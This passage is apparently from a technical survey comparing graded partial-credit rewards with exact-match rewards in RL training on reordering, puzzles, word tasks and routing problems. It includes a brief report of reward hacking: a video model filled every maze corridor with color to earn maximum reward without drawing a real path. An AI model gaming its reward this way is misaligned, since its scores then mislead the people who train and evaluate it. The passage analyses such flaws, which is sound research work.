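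A graded reward can still rank the two routes, but the order depends on what it measures. If it measures the share of moves completed correctly before the first mistake, the first route gets 17/20 (0.85) and the second gets 2/20 (0.1). If it measures the distance to the exit, the second route scores higher, although nearly all of it has to change. *DiffThinker* (2025) uses the first rule to train Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, on mazes, because exact match gave too little signal. For Sudoku, its reward is the share of the 81 cells that match the solution. If the model swaps two digits in one row of a correct grid, it still gets 79/81 (0.98), though two columns now contain a repeated digit.

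### Putting passages back in order

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, compared a graded reward with exact match on an ordering task. They wanted to improve how models read long documents without paying for annotations. A program removes two, four, six or eight passages from a document and shuffles them, and the model has to assign each passage to its original gap. Under the graded reward, an answer that uses every passage once gets the share of gaps it fills correctly, and any other answer gets 0.

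With two gaps, the rewards are identical, because one misplaced passage makes both wrong. With eight gaps, the best wrong answer swaps two passages and gets 0.75. An answer that puts the first passage last and moves the others up by one gets 0. That score is fair here because each gap has its own surrounding text, so all eight passages are in the wrong place. It would be harsh if only the order of the passages relative to each other mattered.

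As the number of items increases, the number of possible orders grows quickly, and so does the advantage of partial credit. The next table is for a model that guesses at random and writes eight answers per document, as in the experiment.

| Gaps | Possible orders | Chance that all eight guesses are wrong | Average graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 24 | 71% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 720 | 98.9% | 0.17 |
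| 8 | 40,320 | 99.98% | 0.13 |

Training started with two gaps and worked up to eight, so even exact match gave a usable signal at first. The researchers tested the trained models on RULER, a benchmark of tasks such as tracking variables and finding frequent words in long texts. With the graded reward, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 58.8 to 67.1 and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.9 to 72.2. With exact match, Llama did about as well, but Qwen did much worse.

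Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made training unstable. That may be part of the cause, but the Qwen model also got worse in runs where rewards weren't rare. When they trained it on 5,000 documents that all had two gaps, its score fell to 64.8, while Llama's rose to 64.0. With two gaps, the two rewards are the same, and a random guess is right half the time. Something other than rare rewards can therefore hurt Qwen, and it may explain some of the loss under exact match.

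RULER also doesn't measure how well a model reorders passages, so the comparison can't show which reward teaches reordering better. The researchers tracked reordering on 500 held-out documents while they trained Qwen. The graded score rose first, then the share of fully correct orders, as one would hope with partial credit.

### Three puzzles with different starting points

The clearest evidence on the starting success rate comes from a model that produces video. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, gave a 5-billion-parameter model a picture of a puzzle and had it generate a clip of the puzzle being solved. A program then reads the frames and checks them against the rules. There were three kinds of puzzle:

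- In a maze, the model draws a path from start to exit.
- In FlowFree, it connects pairs of colored dots with paths that don't cross and that together fill the grid.
- In Sokoban, a figure pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back.

After SFT on solution videos, the model solved about two thirds of the mazes but almost none of the other puzzles. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, using 16 clips per puzzle. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test puzzles solved.

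| Puzzle | After SFT | After twice as much SFT | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Sokoban | 2.9 | 2.7 | – | 6.1 |

For mazes, a binary reward for success was enough, and its 0.7-point lead over the graded reward could easily be due to chance. For FlowFree, 1,000 training steps with the binary reward achieved nothing, while the graded reward tripled the success rate. Zhu and colleagues report the same lack of signal for Sokoban but give no figures. The amount of training may differ between the columns, since the graded run made one pass over 30,000 mixed puzzles.

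A low starting rate doesn't fully explain the FlowFree result. If every puzzle were equally hard, a success rate of 2.4% would put at least one success in 32% of groups of 16. The true share is probably lower, because successes are likely to cluster on small grids. In the film-quotation experiment, Qwen2-7B started not much higher, at 3.5%, and still learned the line almost perfectly from the sparse reward. But that model had to produce the same output every time, so each success made the next one more likely. Solving one FlowFree grid may not help much with the next, because the dots are in different places.

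The graded rewards combine several checks:

| Puzzle | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maze | Connection from start to exit × respect for walls |
| FlowFree | 0.35 for keeping the dots, 0.30 for connected colors, 0.20 for filled cells, 0.15 for valid paths |
| Sokoban | 0.5 for boxes on targets, 0.5 for legal moves |

The researchers multiply the two maze scores because adding them would separate good and bad clips less sharply. The FlowFree weights look odd by comparison, since a clip that leaves the puzzle untouched earns 0.35 for keeping the dots, more than twice what valid paths can add. That bonus cancels out when every clip in a group earns it, but it shows how far the reward is from measuring complete solutions, and 92% of the grids remained unsolved.

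In one maze run without the penalty for drifting from the original model, the video model also exploited its reward by filling every corridor with color. This connected the start and exit, and no path crossed a wall, so the model earned the maximum reward. A binary reward wouldn't have helped, because the success check has the same two conditions. Both versions reward something like recall without penalizing extra squares, as did several of the box and tool-call rewards. Zhu and colleagues kept the drift penalty and left the reward unchanged.

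The percentages are weak evidence of how a language model would do on these puzzles, because a video model refines all its frames together from random noise, whereas a language model writes one token after another. But training compares outputs within a group the same way for both, so both learn equally little from a group of 16 failures with equal rewards.

### Near misses that resist repair

Partial credit is most useful when a nearly correct answer is also nearly finished. In puzzles, a nearly correct answer is often far from finished. Suppose a 5 × 5 FlowFree grid has five colors, and the model connects four of them so that their paths wall in one of the remaining dots. If each check gives a share of its weight and 22 of the 25 cells are filled, the reward is about 0.89, even though connecting the fifth color may require rerouting all the others.

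Sokoban is worse, because some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never leave it. If one of two boxes is on its target, the other is stuck in a corner and every move was legal, the reward is 0.75. A clip that ends two pushes short of a solution, with each box one push from its target, gets only 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on whether the puzzle can still be solved. A better one might be based on how many moves remain, and be zero once the puzzle can't be solved. The solver that Zhu and colleagues used to generate their levels could probably compute that number for small puzzles, but they used it only to make the data.

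Partial credit can also fail because the model never earns any. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on ten kinds of small tasks with words and letters, once with a binary reward and once with a graded one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Tasks on the structure of words | Tasks on sequences of words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
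| Binary reward | 14.8 | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| Graded reward | 15.7 | 25.1 | 20.4 |

The graded reward roughly doubled the improvement, and almost all of its lead came from the tasks on sequences. That fits the design to some extent, since three of the five structure tasks used exact match in both runs. Two of the graded formulas are

$$r_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{1+(\text{error})^2} \qquad r_{\text{length}} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|\text{words written}-\text{words requested}|}{\text{words requested}}\right)$$

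A count that is off by one gets 0.5. A sentence of 36 words gets 0.97 when the prompt asked for 37, so hitting the exact number earns very little extra reward, as with edit distance. Even so, accuracy on the tasks about length rose from 4.9% to 27.2%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have helped by magnifying these small differences.

In another task, the model must shuffle a sentence so that no word stays next to an original neighbor. Accuracy stayed at 0.17% after training with the graded reward, which falls with each pair of neighbors left together. Even a random shuffle of a long sentence leaves only about two such pairs, so with 100 words it would earn a reward of 0.98 on average and succeed completely about 13% of the time.

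A model that scores 0.17% must therefore be failing in some other way. It most likely drops or repeats words, because the reward is 0 unless the answer contains exactly the original ones. If every sample in a group fails that condition, the graded part of the reward never applies and the group provides no training signal. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They could have tested this explanation by giving credit for the share of words preserved.

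### Routes that have to obey constraints

In delivery planning, a solution can satisfy some constraints and break others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write solutions to seven such problems directly, without calling a solver. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization*, did the same with a vision-language model that also sees a drawing of each problem. A solution is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. Three of the problems are about routes:

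- The traveling salesman has to visit every city once by the shortest tour.
- In orienteering, a traveler collects as many points as possible within a distance limit.
- In vehicle routing, trucks with limited capacity have to serve every customer.

Both models first learned from 500,000 solved examples per problem. Jiang and colleagues looked at the infeasible answers to 300 problems and found that most exceeded a limit only slightly. A route was a little too long or a truck a little too full, which tends to improve the score if one ignores the limit.

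Their reward adds a weight for each satisfied constraint to a term for the quality of the solution:

$$r = w_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i + \frac{\alpha}{1+\text{shortfall}}$$

Here $w_0$ is a format reward, $c_i$ is 1 if the solution satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the shortfall is how much worse the solution is than the best known one. Text that the program can't parse gets 0. The reward gives partial credit for satisfying some constraints but none for nearly satisfying one. A solution that puts one crate too many on a truck loses as much reward as one that loads the truck to twice its limit. This strictness seems well chosen, since slight violations were the main problem.

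Neither part of the reward would work alone. Rewarding constraints alone would have a trivial solution, since a traveler who never leaves home stays within the distance limit. Rewarding quality alone would encourage overloading. If an overloaded plan is 5% shorter than the best legal one, its shortfall is −0.05 and its quality term is $1.05\,\alpha$, more than the $\alpha$ that the best legal plan gets. Jiang and colleagues' printed formula includes the quality term for any answer that the program can parse, although they write elsewhere that infeasible solutions get 0 for quality. Yan and colleagues explicitly reward quality only if the solution is feasible.

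The next table gives results before and after reinforcement learning. The shortfalls are averages over feasible solutions only.

| Problem | Feasible, text model | Shortfall, text model | Feasible, vision model | Shortfall, vision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman | 89% → 91% | 2.30% → 2.32% | 78% → 98% | 2.15% → 2.40% |
| Orienteering | 54% → 92% | 2.32% → 4.25% | 63% → 97% | 1.67% → 2.12% |
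| Vehicle routing | 59% → 80% | 6.02% → 8.27% | 48% → 77% | 4.43% → 4.74% |

Feasibility improved a lot, but the shortfall grew in every row. The solutions didn't necessarily get worse, because the average now includes problems that the model used to fail. In orienteering, if the text model's original 54 feasible solutions per 100 stayed as good, the 38 new ones would need an average shortfall of 7.0% to produce the new figure. Jiang and colleagues make the same argument and report that the share of problems solved to within a given shortfall hardly fell.

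Neither team tried a sparse reward. Their models already produced feasible solutions 48% to 89% of the time on these problems, so a reward given only for feasible solutions, and scaled by their quality, would probably have provided plenty of signal. The maze results also suggest this, as does the earlier finding in *Beyond Inference-Time Search* that a graded penalty didn't substitute for requiring feasibility.

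Because a program can check a route cheaply, a user can also ask for several and keep the best feasible one. With eight attempts, the vision model found a feasible solution to 98% of the vehicle routing problems, compared with 77% with one attempt. The choice of reward may depend on how many attempts the user can afford. In a small student project on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, a sparse reward gave the better results for a single attempt and a graded reward did better with several. (The difference for a single attempt nearly vanished on a larger test set.)

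### From partial credit to exact match

Training could begin with a graded reward and switch to exact match once complete solutions are common, but none of the direct comparisons in this section tested this. Xiao and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the difficulty during training. Moving from few gaps to many beat a random mix by about two points on both models, so an easy start helps. Switching the reward too early would bring back the zero-variance groups that partial credit was meant to prevent.

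GRPO offers a way to get much of the effect without choosing a moment to switch. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL*, use a reward of the form

$$r = C + \alpha S$$

where $C$ is 1 for a complete solution and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a partial score between 0 and 1. The next table works out the advantages for four routes through a maze, with $S$ as the share of correct squares and $\alpha = 0.1$.

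| Share of squares correct | Solved | Advantage from the share alone | Advantage from $C + 0.1\,S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Yes | +1.10 | +1.73 |
| 0.9 | No | +0.73 | −0.51 |
| 0.6 | No | −0.37 | −0.58 |
| 0.3 | No | −1.46 | −0.64 |

The share alone pushes the model toward the near miss as well as the solution. With the bonus for success, training favors only the complete route in groups that contain one, as it would with an exact-match reward. If no route in the group succeeds, $C$ is 0 for all of them and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\alpha$, so partial credit works at full strength, as in a graded reward. Some researchers leave out this division, and then $\alpha$ does not cancel.

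Wu and colleagues also make the partial score coarse because they consider small differences in it mostly noise. For mazes and Sudoku, they divide the grid into nine blocks. A block with seven to nine matching cells gets 1, one with four to six gets 2/3, and any other gets 1/3. A Sudoku grid with 18 wrong digits, two in each block, therefore gets the same partial score as the correct solution, and only $C$ differs between them. They report that, with 40% of the samples, training with such tiered rewards matched or beat ordinary GRPO.

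*SSL* includes a proof that, of two models with the same success rate, the one with the better average partial score gets the higher average reward. But a model that solves fewer puzzles can still get a higher average reward if its partial scores are good enough. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a model that solves 40% of its puzzles with an average partial score of 0.5 gets 0.65, while one that solves 30% with an average of 0.8 gets 0.70. A smaller $\alpha$ makes this less likely. *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (2025) also combines two rewards with fixed weights for Sudoku, one for a solved grid and one for filling the cells in a particular order. Its check for a solved grid rejects any answer that gives one cell two different digits, so a model can't hedge as it could with some tool-call rewards.
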